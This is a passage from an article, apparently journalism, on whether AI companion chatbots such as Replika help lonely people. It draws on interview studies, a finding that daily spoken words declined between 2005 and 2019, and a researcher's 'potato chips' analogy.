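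For others, advice to talk to a person isn't much use. One of Yuan and colleagues' interviewees said a chatbot had suggested reaching out to more people, "but then there was no one with me". The young woman who found Replika sufficient might also spend an evening alone chatting with it, but she had a partner, and had tried to spend more time with people but found it too much effort. A chatbot that made it easier to contact somebody could help her, but it would do little for a person who has nobody to contact.

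Chatbots can't be the original reason many people have so little company. The Association for Psychological Science reports that Valeria Pfeifer and a colleague analysed recordings of more than 2,000 people's daily lives and found that the number of words people spoke fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019. Some of those words had moved into text messages, but Pfeifer argues that typed conversations are worse at building trust.

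Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but shouldn't replace better food. The comparison holds only if chatbots help severely lonely people at least a little. Dunn says that researchers don't yet know whether they do, and that such people may also be most at risk of withdrawing further.
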